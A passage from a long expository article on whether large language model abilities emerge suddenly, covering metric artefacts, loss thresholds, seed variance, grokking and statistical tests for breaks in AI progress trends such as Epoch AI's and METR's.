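In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, combined this effect with the finding that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows. If the loss per token is a power law in the number of parameters $N$, an answer of $L$ tokens gives

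$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{exact match} \approx p(N)^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The next table applies the formula to 20-token answers from an invented family of models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
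|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.8 | 45% | 11.0 | 0.00001% |
| 100 million | 0.4 | 67% | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.025 | 98% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a chart of exact match, the first three models seem to have no ability and the next three seem to gain it quickly, although the loss halves from each model to the next. Because $p^{20}$ is a continuous conversion, it can steepen the curve but can't add a true discontinuity, so a developer who trained more sizes would find a gradual rise.

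A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the 100-million-parameter model would score zero about 97% of the time. Testers would need roughly 3,000 questions to expect one fully correct answer from it.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that misunderstands a question tends to get many tokens wrong at once, and when errors cluster in this way, $p^{20}$ overstates how much the scoring rule bends the curve. In the extreme case, where all 20 tokens are right together or wrong together, the exact-match score equals the per-token accuracy and the distortion disappears.

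The usual scoring rule for multiple-choice questions has a threshold, since a model earns a point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. On a question with two options, moving from 49% to 51% on the right one changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better). Accuracy jumps if a model family crosses the threshold on many questions at about the same scale, but rises gradually if it crosses them at widely different scales.

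### Re-scoring the old results

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, which outside researchers could use in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two 2-digit numbers and added two 4-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on four- or five-digit answers rose suddenly with model size. They then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each one. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

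They also generated many more test problems and scored them by exact match again. Every model now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts. The change of rule had shown that the models' answers were getting closer to correct before the exact-match score visibly rose, and the extra problems showed that the exact-match score itself had never been flat.

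Four model sizes are weak evidence that performance rises smoothly. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a step between them would be hard to tell from a gradual rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results for models that they could not query. They used an "emergence score" that divides the range of a series by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared change). For example, the series 10, 20, 30 and 50 has a range of 40 and a typical change of 10, so its emergence score is 4. A straight line has an emergence score of 3 with four points and 9 with ten. The cut-off therefore needs to depend on the number of sizes, and a high score only suggests a jump.

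At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues also used *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list compiled by hand by Wei, one of the original researchers. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities on it appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. That percentage alone is weak evidence, since many tasks may use those two rules. BIG-Bench often scores the same answers under other rules too, and the jumps are missing there, which is stronger evidence.

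The remaining 8% are sometimes mistaken for abilities that survived the test, but other rules on the list are sharp too. One, ROUGE-L-Sum, scores an answer by the longest word sequences it shares with reference texts. In simulations, that score fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

Searching many curves for jumps also turns up some by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 possible curves. If noise alone made one smooth curve in a thousand look like it had a jump, searching them all would turn up about 88 false jumps.

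Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They then created a jump in image models, where nobody had reported one. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild pictures, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a picture as rebuilt only if its error was below a cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

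These results show that a scoring rule is enough to produce the published curves, but not that it produced all of them, and the paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities. In an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer made the stronger claim that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, but the experiments support the paper's more cautious claim.

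A steep exact-match curve can also matter even if the underlying skill grew gradually. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless, so the benefit to users may appear suddenly. Partial credit can mislead too, because a model can earn it without the skill being tested. In long addition, for example, a model can get the last digit right without being able to carry.

### Thresholds in pre-training loss

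*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Much of the evidence on the other side comes from researchers who trained their own models and so could measure more than a final score.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training loss, the average loss on the text a model learns from, rather than by size. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They added 28 smaller models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters. All the models used the same data, tokenisation and architecture. They were tested on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese.

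Models of different sizes but equal loss performed about equally well, so the results fell on one curve per task. On eight of the tasks, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese), it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next token is about 11%. Below 2.2, scores climbed gradually, so these curves bend but do not jump.

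The loss threshold can be converted into a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training data, the usual scaling law is

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size removes, and $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are constants. Setting $L(N)$ equal to the threshold $\eta$ and solving for $N$ gives the smallest model that beats chance:

$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

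A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it is trained on more or better data. This fits the results on MMLU, where Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

To check whether grading caused the bend, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but it had not yet become better than the score of a model that knows nothing. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has a Brier score (now summed over all the options) of

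$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.75$$

On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, because it scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. It can lower its score to 0.75 without learning anything about the answers, by giving each option a probability of 25%. A smooth improvement in the Brier score is therefore evidence of growing ability only where the score is below 0.75. The same check applies to LaMDA's smooth curves.

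Another possible explanation is the format. A model might know the answers but stay at chance until it learned to connect them with the letters A to D. Du and colleagues have partial evidence against this, because performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the beginning. They attribute the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies the text that contains the answers.

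The evidence for a bend is fairly strong on the two exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It is weaker on the GSM8K word problems, because re-scoring the exams can't rule out an effect of exact match on GSM8K. The value of 2.2 depends on the choice of training text and tokens, so other developers can't use it as a warning level.

### Training the same model many times

A curve of performance against scale usually has one model at each size. Repeating the training with a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, might give quite a different result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026) by training small models up to 250 times at each size.

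In one experiment, models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the 200 runs formed two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that largely failed. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

In an invented example, successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 10%, and the share of successes rises steadily with size.

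| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| Second | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| Third | 55% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 70% | 66% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model at each size has a 39% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 10% to 90%, at a size that depends on luck. In about half of all cases, at least one larger model will do worse than a smaller one. An occasional drop on a published curve hints that random variation also contributed to the rises.

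Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over the test. The clusters remained, which is good but not conclusive evidence, because a steep continuous measure can also split one broad cluster into two. For example, if the log-odds of success varied widely across runs in a single bell curve, the probabilities would pile up near 0 and 1. Clusters are most convincing when no runs fall between them, because a change of scale can narrow an empty gap but can't fill it.

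They also repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Full retraining would have required too much compute, so they reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, one cluster scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 versions performed around or above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently with 10%.

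The models that scored near zero on this four-option test did much worse than the 25% expected from guessing because they failed to answer in the required format. The jump between the clusters therefore mainly reflects an improvement in following the format, and only scores above 25% reflect knowledge of the subjects. The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the ordinary training loss of the same 80 models formed one smooth cluster, so a developer watching only training loss would have seen nothing unusual.

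A third set of experiments concerned grammar. English speakers turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving the main auxiliary verb, which gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fitted both rules, and only the test distinguished them. When 10% of the other training sentences had a structure that favoured the correct rule, some of the 80 runs scored 0% and others scored 80–100%. When the share was 90%, the scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but a few scored 0%.

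Zhao and colleagues conclude that both sides of the dispute are partly right. Individual runs do differ in kind, which contradicts the view that a better metric will always smooth out a jump. But the size at which a single series jumps need not be the size at which the skill becomes learnable. In the addition task, successful runs first appeared at three layers or two attention heads, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. One-layer models never learned the general method, however wide they were.

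Training several models at each size can separate the effect of scale from luck. If nearly all runs fail at one size and nearly all succeed at the next, scale probably caused the rise. If some runs succeed and others fail at both sizes, the useful forecast is the probability of success. Repeated training is hardly practical at the frontier, where one run can be extremely expensive, so it is still uncertain how often the newest models vary in this way.

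### Grokking and other changes within a single run

The best-known sudden change within a single training run is grokking. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the original experiments, in which Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). Long after the networks had learned the training examples, their accuracy on new examples was still at chance level, and then it suddenly became almost perfect.

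The usual explanation is that a network first memorises its examples and later learns the rule. Researchers who examined the internals of such networks found that the structure needed for the rule builds up gradually while accuracy on new examples stays flat. A theoretical model by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel treats memorising and generalising as two competing stable states. Training can shift the balance between them, and the network then switches from one to the other, much as water turns to steam.

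Large language models may behave differently because they see far more text and usually underfit it overall. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model might still memorise some patterns, such as additions, long before it learns the rest of its data, and that something similar to grokking could then happen to individual skills.

A logarithmic axis for training steps can make a late rise look more abrupt than it was. If accuracy climbs between step 100,000 and step 200,000, the rise takes up half the width of a chart with a linear axis that ends at step 200,000, but only about 6% of the width if the axis is logarithmic and starts at step 1.

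Hong and Hong looked for a sudden change on an ordinary axis. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on a small collection of Shakespeare's text, one character at a time, with five seeds and 600 epochs (an epoch is a full pass through the data). At each checkpoint, they counted a word in the model's output as correct if it occurred in the collection and incorrect if it didn't. Several measures changed together between about epochs 230 and 250. The average length of correct words began to rise steeply from about 1.5 characters towards 2.5, and the variety of incorrect words peaked before collapsing, but the loss curve showed no break.

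Their main statistic is the index of dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. They counted correct words in blocks of 21 words, and the index fell from about 1 to below 1. For incorrect words, it rose from below 1 to about 1. Hong and Hong interpret this reversal as a reorganisation of the model, but simple arithmetic predicts much of it. If each word is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a block has mean $21q$ and variance $21q(1-q)$, so

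$$D_{\text{correct}} = \frac{21q(1-q)}{21q} = 1 - q, \qquad D_{\text{incorrect}} = q$$

As $q$ rises from 5% to 80%, the index falls from 0.95 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.8 for incorrect ones. The index for incorrect words would overtake the index for correct words even if the model improved at a steady rate.

The formula doesn't explain why the index for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the change, or why the variety of incorrect words peaked. But a single wrong character makes a word incorrect, so sorting words into correct and incorrect works like exact match on short answers. Hong and Hong argue that several measures changing at once rules out an artefact, but all of them depend on this sorting, so a scoring effect would appear in all of them too. A better check would be to track the probability the model gives to the right next letter, such as "u"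 after "yo". If that also changed abruptly across many words, the case for a real reorganisation would be much stronger.

### Stages inside the model

Measures that don't depend on any task avoid the scoring problem. One of them is the local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. It describes how precisely a model's parameters have to be set to keep its loss low. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds that of the trained model by at most $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

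$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Take a model with one parameter $w$ and its best setting at zero. If the loss is $w^2$, the settings within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum span a length of $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is one half. If the loss is $w^4$, the valley is flatter, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is one quarter. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. The coefficient therefore works as a count of the parameters that matter, with less weight on those that matter only slightly.

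Researchers estimate $\lambda$ at many checkpoints by sampling parameter values close to the current ones. A rise suggests that the model is becoming more complex, and a fall suggests that it is moving to a simpler solution. They place a boundary between stages of training where the curve levels off between two such changes. This can divide a run into stages even if the loss falls smoothly throughout. The estimates are noisy and depend on the sampling settings, so a plateau in $\lambda$ needs the same test against a stated margin as a plateau in scores.

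A change in $\lambda$ shows that the model's structure changed but doesn't identify the ability that changed with it, so researchers have to compare the stages with separate behavioural tests. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) sets a more demanding standard, building on work by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell. It requires a compact mechanism inside the model that tracks the ability, changes the behaviour when researchers intervene on it, and predicts the behaviour without the details of individual parameters. Such evidence exists for a handful of abilities, but nobody has tested most of the 137 on Wei's list in this way.

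This standard concerns a different meaning of "emergent". Berti and colleagues point out that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the physicists' sense, in which a system acquires a simpler description at a higher level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) similarly argues that disputes about metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, because an ability is emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the individual neurons. An ability could meet either definition and still grow gradually. Showing that it arrived suddenly requires measurements over time, even if a mechanism inside the model shows that the ability is real.

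### Many small steps under a smooth average

Sudden changes in single skills are compatible with a smooth loss curve. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that language consists of many discrete subtasks, or "quanta", which a network learns one at a time. Larger networks can learn more of these subtasks. On this view, each skill appears suddenly, but there are so many skills that the average looks smooth.

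A simple version of the hypothesis even produces a power law. Suppose a network learns skills in order of usefulness, and the $k$-th skill lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is now positive. After $n$ skills, the loss that remains for the others to remove is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Dividing the next skill's contribution by this remainder gives roughly $\alpha/n$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1,000 skills learned, the next skill removes about 0.05% of the remaining loss. No one would notice that on a loss curve, even if the skill mattered to users or to safety.

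A benchmark that requires several of these skills together would stay at zero until the network had learned the last of them. Exact match on a gradually improving skill produces a similar curve, but partial credit can distinguish the two cases. With partial credit, the score rises smoothly if the ability grows gradually, but in up to five steps if it depends on five discrete skills that each earn credit. Seeing this difference requires many checkpoints.

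The hypothesis also explains why a smooth average can't settle the dispute. When researchers average hundreds of tasks, jumps at different scales merge into a smooth curve. Plotting individual tasks or questions can reveal the jumps, ideally with a continuous measure such as the probability of the right answer.

Individual curves are much noisier, however, and a search through many of them will find steps that are due to chance. Suppose ten successive checkpoints each try a question once, and the true success rate stays at 50%. The chance of five failures followed by five successes is 1 in 1,024, so a benchmark with 1,000 such questions would contain about one perfect step by luck. Repeated attempts or fresh questions would show that the step wasn't a real change in ability.

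## Testing for a break in progress over time

Repeated attempts can show that an apparent step on a single question is false, but an analyst testing for a break in a frontier series has only the ten or twenty existing records. The analyst usually fits several types of curve to these records and compares how well they fit, adjusting for differences in flexibility.

### Fitting the rival shapes

For example, ten equally spaced releases might score 2, 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 21, 25, 31 and 35. Progress speeds up somewhere, but the change could be sudden or gradual. The analyst can fit each candidate shape by least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared errors. In the table below, the step is a single line with a one-off shift, and the bend is two lines that meet at the breakpoint. The "separate lines" need not meet, so they allow both a step and a change in slope.

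A curve with more parameters can usually get closer to the data even if its extra features aren't real. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for this:

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\frac{S}{n} + k \ln n$$

Here $S$ is the sum of squared errors, $n$ is the number of releases and $k$ is the number of parameters, including the date of any break. Lower values are better. With ten releases, an extra parameter lowers the value only if it reduces $S$ by more than about a fifth.

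The analyst also checks each curve by fitting it to the first seven releases, with at least two on each side of any break, and using it to predict the three latest. The last column gives the typical (root mean square) error of these predictions.

| Curve | Parameters | Squared error | BIC | Error on releases 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 45.3 | 19.7 | 6.2 |
| Step | 4 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 3.7 |
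| Quadratic | 3 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Bend | 4 | 2.1 | −6.5 | 2.8 |
| Separate lines | 5 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 2.8 |

The bend has the best BIC. The separate lines fit equally well, but they meet just before the fifth release, so allowing a step between them adds to the penalty without improving the fit. The best-fitting step is a drop of six points after the second release, with a steeper line throughout. This fit scores better than the straight line on both measures, so an analyst who looked only at the fit scores could mistake the drop for a breakthrough.

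The errors on later releases don't settle whether the change was sudden (the bend) or gradual (the quadratic), because a minor rule about segment length determines which model predicts better. With only seven releases to fit, the best bend falls after the fifth, so the new slope is based on two points and is too steep. If the analyst requires at least three releases on each side, the bend moves to just before the fifth release and its error falls from 2.8 to 0.6.

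### The cost of searching for the breakpoint

If the analyst knows in advance when a break might have occurred, the Chow test can check for it. The test compares one fit to the whole series with separate fits before and after the date:

$$F = \frac{(S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}})/q}{(S_{\text{before}} + S_{\text{after}})/(n - 2q)}$$

Here $q$ is the number of parameters that may change. In a long series without a break, $qF$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and when $q = 1$ it exceeds 3.84 5% of the time.

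Usually, though, the analyst tries many dates and reports the one with the largest $F$. Each extra date is another chance for noise to look like a break, so the threshold must be higher. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003), a correction to a 1993 paper, gives thresholds from 100,000 simulations. The table shows how they rise as the analyst searches more of the series.

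| Dates searched | 5% critical value, one changing parameter |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 |
| Middle 10% of the series | 5.65 |
| Middle 20% | 6.40 |
| Middle 40% | 7.47 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

The middle 70% is the usual range, because a break near either end leaves too few observations on one side. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated a threshold of 8.86 for this range without simulation. The simulated value is slightly low, partly because the simulations check a continuous process only at separate points and can miss its peaks. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives 8.85. If both the level and the slope may change, the threshold rises from 5.99 to 11.87.

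An analyst who searched the middle 70% of each series for a break but still used the critical value of 3.84 would find a "significant" break in more than a third of long series that have none.

BIC gives less protection than it seems to in a short series. If the date counts as a parameter, a single change must pass a threshold of about $2 \ln n$ on the same scale. This threshold is 5.0 for 12 records and reaches 8.86 only at about 84, and few frontier series are that long. Andrews's thresholds are also only a rough guide for short series, because they describe long ones. Zivot also warns that the distribution of a related test changes when an explanatory variable is a time trend, as in every progress curve. It is safer to simulate many unbroken series of the same length and noise, run the full search on each, and count how often it finds a break as large as the one in the real data.

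A significant result still doesn't show that progress changed suddenly. Zivot applied the test to 200 simulated observations in which the effect of one variable on another drifted slightly at every observation. The largest $F$ was 113, far above the threshold of about 6 for that case, and the search placed a break at observation 77, although the data had no break. The test correctly rejected a constant relationship, but it could represent the change only as a break at a single date.

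### Noise that carries over between releases

All these thresholds assume that the errors are independent. If a lucky release tends to be followed by another lucky one, several scores in a row will lie above the trend, and that looks like a step.

Suppose each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation fades geometrically. Over a long stretch, the variance of the average is then larger than the usual formula implies by a factor of

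$$\frac{1 + \rho}{1 - \rho} = \frac{1.5}{0.5} = 3$$

A test for a change in level that ignores this dependence between errors over time produces values about three times too large. The correct threshold of 8.86 then acts like one of 2.95, and the search will find false breaks in more than half of long series. Perron and Yamamoto note that statisticians have extended the theory to dependent errors, but the correction requires an estimate of the dependence, which is hard to obtain from a dozen records.

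Frontier scores probably have correlated errors. Successive models from one developer share training data and methods, so a test suite that happens to favour one of them will favour several in a row. Daily data make this far worse, because most daily values are copies carried forward from earlier days. If an analyst turns 12 records into 700 daily values and treats them as independent, an extra parameter needs to reduce the squared error by only about 1% to lower the BIC, compared with 19% for the original 12 records.

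### Epoch AI's test of four metrics

The most thorough application of these methods to AI is the April 2026 study by Epoch AI. It asks whether progress has accelerated on four metrics:

- the ECI, with an added result for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index that combines individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and the MathArena collection
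- an index from the second version of WeirdML

Epoch AI prepared the data for each metric in four ways. One version is the frontier series, and another contains the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two are the daily staircase and the straight lines between records. Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version, with $t$ in years since the first observation:

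| Curve | Form | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a + bt$ | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Independent lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Step and slope change allowed |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a trend with one breakpoint, as BIC prefers | Break at a date taken from the data |
| Log-augmented linear | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
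| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Gradual acceleration |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rate grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in a long text before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

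Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on all later data. It then added one observation, fitted the curve again and repeated the process to the end of the series. For the other metrics, the first fit used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured errors at several distances, from the next observation to a year ahead, and chose six months as the main one. For the two versions based on releases, it also averaged the errors by day so that months with many releases would not count for more.

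To check whether a curve ranked first only because of one or two models, Epoch AI dropped single observations, or blocks containing a tenth of the daily data, and ranked the curves again. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best fit overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance, then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. These conclusions held across the four ways of preparing the data.

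There is strong evidence that a constant rate no longer fits the three metrics, but the evidence for a sudden break is weaker, because several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each metric and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models also benefits from hindsight. The type of model decides which line applies, so there is no need to search for a break date, but nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models. The validation windows also overlap, so the early windows repeatedly count the same surprise.

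The label "reasoning" doesn't identify a single cause of the acceleration, because developers began to use both more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning over the same few months. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The three accelerating metrics mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward them automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

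WeirdML may be an example of this. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. But the index covers only about a year before the first reasoning models, so it might also have missed a real break.

### Whether the metrics share a distortion

The three metrics agree, but they are not independent. The ECI and the mathematics index both use FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, and all three metrics score many of the same models. The critic who argues that capability has no good y-axis also suggests that the tests may account for part of the 2024 acceleration.

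Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If these benchmarks tilted the ECI towards the skills that the newest models were best at, general capability would seem to accelerate. The statistical model would attribute the effect partly to higher capability and partly to higher discrimination in the new benchmarks. Benchmarks released since 2024 do have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones, and about twice when the model is fitted without its penalty on extreme values.

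METR's suite also joins different sets of tasks. Its shortest tasks, a set called SWAA, are single software actions that take people from about a second to a minute. Most of the rest belong to HCAST, a collection of longer tasks. Plotted against release date, the share of tasks that models complete starts to rise faster at around 25%, close to where the SWAA tasks run out. If HCAST tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than SWAA tasks do, steady progress in capability would make scores rise faster from that point on.

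The other two metrics fit this account loosely. WeirdML, a single benchmark with lower discrimination, shows no acceleration. The mathematics index includes one older benchmark whose discrimination is 30–40% below the others', and the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's. The critic admits that they may be seeing a pattern they hoped for in the mathematics index, and calls the overall evidence far from conclusive.

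A real acceleration would also produce this pattern. If models suddenly became better at reasoning, designers would respond with harder reasoning benchmarks, and the two changes would coincide even if the index measured both correctly.

A difference in discrimination can't easily explain a lasting change in the slope of the time horizon. In the logistic model, a task has a 50% success rate when ability equals difficulty, whatever its discrimination. A seam can therefore distort the fitted curve while a model's horizon is near it, but the old growth rate should return once the horizon is well past it. The distortion lasts only if doubling the human time adds less difficulty for long tasks than for short ones.

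The critic also points out that a long task is a chain of short actions, so small improvements multiply. This explains why scores on long tasks climb steeply, but not why the horizon would grow faster. If each action fails with a small probability $e$, the number of actions a model can complete half the time follows from

$$(1 - e)^n = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad n \approx \frac{0.69}{e}$$

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon whether $n$ is 10 or 1,000, so the distortion would have to come from a difference in kind between the two sets of tasks.

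Epoch AI's study predates this objection, and its training-based explanation of WeirdML competes with the critic's. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, answered a related criticism in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on how few tasks the horizons are based on. The essay suggests that the logistic curve itself may produce the exponential trend. The employee replaced the curve with a straight line in the logarithm of task length and still found exponential growth, which they attributed to task lengths being spread over a logarithmic scale and raw scores rising at a roughly constant rate. This largely answers the concern about the curve, but it doesn't resolve the question about the seam, because the raw scores bend there too.

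A fixed set of tests would be more informative. If analysts fitted the trend only to benchmarks that existed before 2024 and still left room for higher scores, a shift towards newer benchmarks could not cause a bend in the trend. But models already score near the maximum on most older benchmarks.

### How quickly a test could detect an acceleration

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon a real acceleration could be detected. They made the models' capability rise at a steady rate and then accelerate, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. In a typical run, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each was scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers discarded scores near 0% and 100%, estimated capability from the rest, and fitted a line with one breakpoint to the estimates for the frontier models. They counted the acceleration as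 detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a set threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold increase took almost as long to detect as a doubling.

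The method's weak point is false alarms. In simulations of steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Both the fast detection and the false alarms probably occur because a slope fitted to two or three months of data is so uncertain that it can pass the threshold early, with or without a real change.

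If an acceleration had occurred in 10 of 100 cases and the method detected all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging cases that need a closer look, and suggest that methods designed for sequential testing might do better.

The simulation also tests the method under favourable conditions. Its benchmarks become harder at a constant rate and don't shift towards the skills of the newest models, so it can't show how well the method would work with the distortion that the critic suspects.

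On the real scores, the same procedure finds a breakpoint in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, on the original scale of Ho and colleagues. The ratio of these slopes, 1.95, fell just short of their threshold of 2, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed the yes-or-no answer. Time horizons give a similar ratio of 1.75, since their doubling time shortened from about seven months to four.

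The breakpoint comes about five months before o1-preview. This could mean that the acceleration began before reasoning models, but a breakpoint fitted to a sparse series is imprecise. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster trend, a fit whose two lines must meet would also tend to place the breakpoint too early. Epoch AI's split avoids this bias because it allows a jump between the lines.

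### Which curve fits METR's horizons

The dispute over how the time horizon will change rests on results from very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizon of frontier models rose from about one hour to about four during 2025, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at roughly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but at none of the six that take two to four hours. The fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes, but one or two more successes could have moved this figure considerably.

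Most tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and developers have commercial reasons to train on both. The essay argues that developers can therefore easily raise the horizon, even unintentionally, without an equal gain on other kinds of task. It gives no direct evidence that anyone trained for the test.

The long-run trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. A commenter on the essay estimated each model's success rate using only tasks of similar length, without assuming a logistic curve. The confidence intervals widened, but the overall trend stayed much the same. Because horizons range from seconds to hours, even an error of 75–150% in one of them barely changes the slope.

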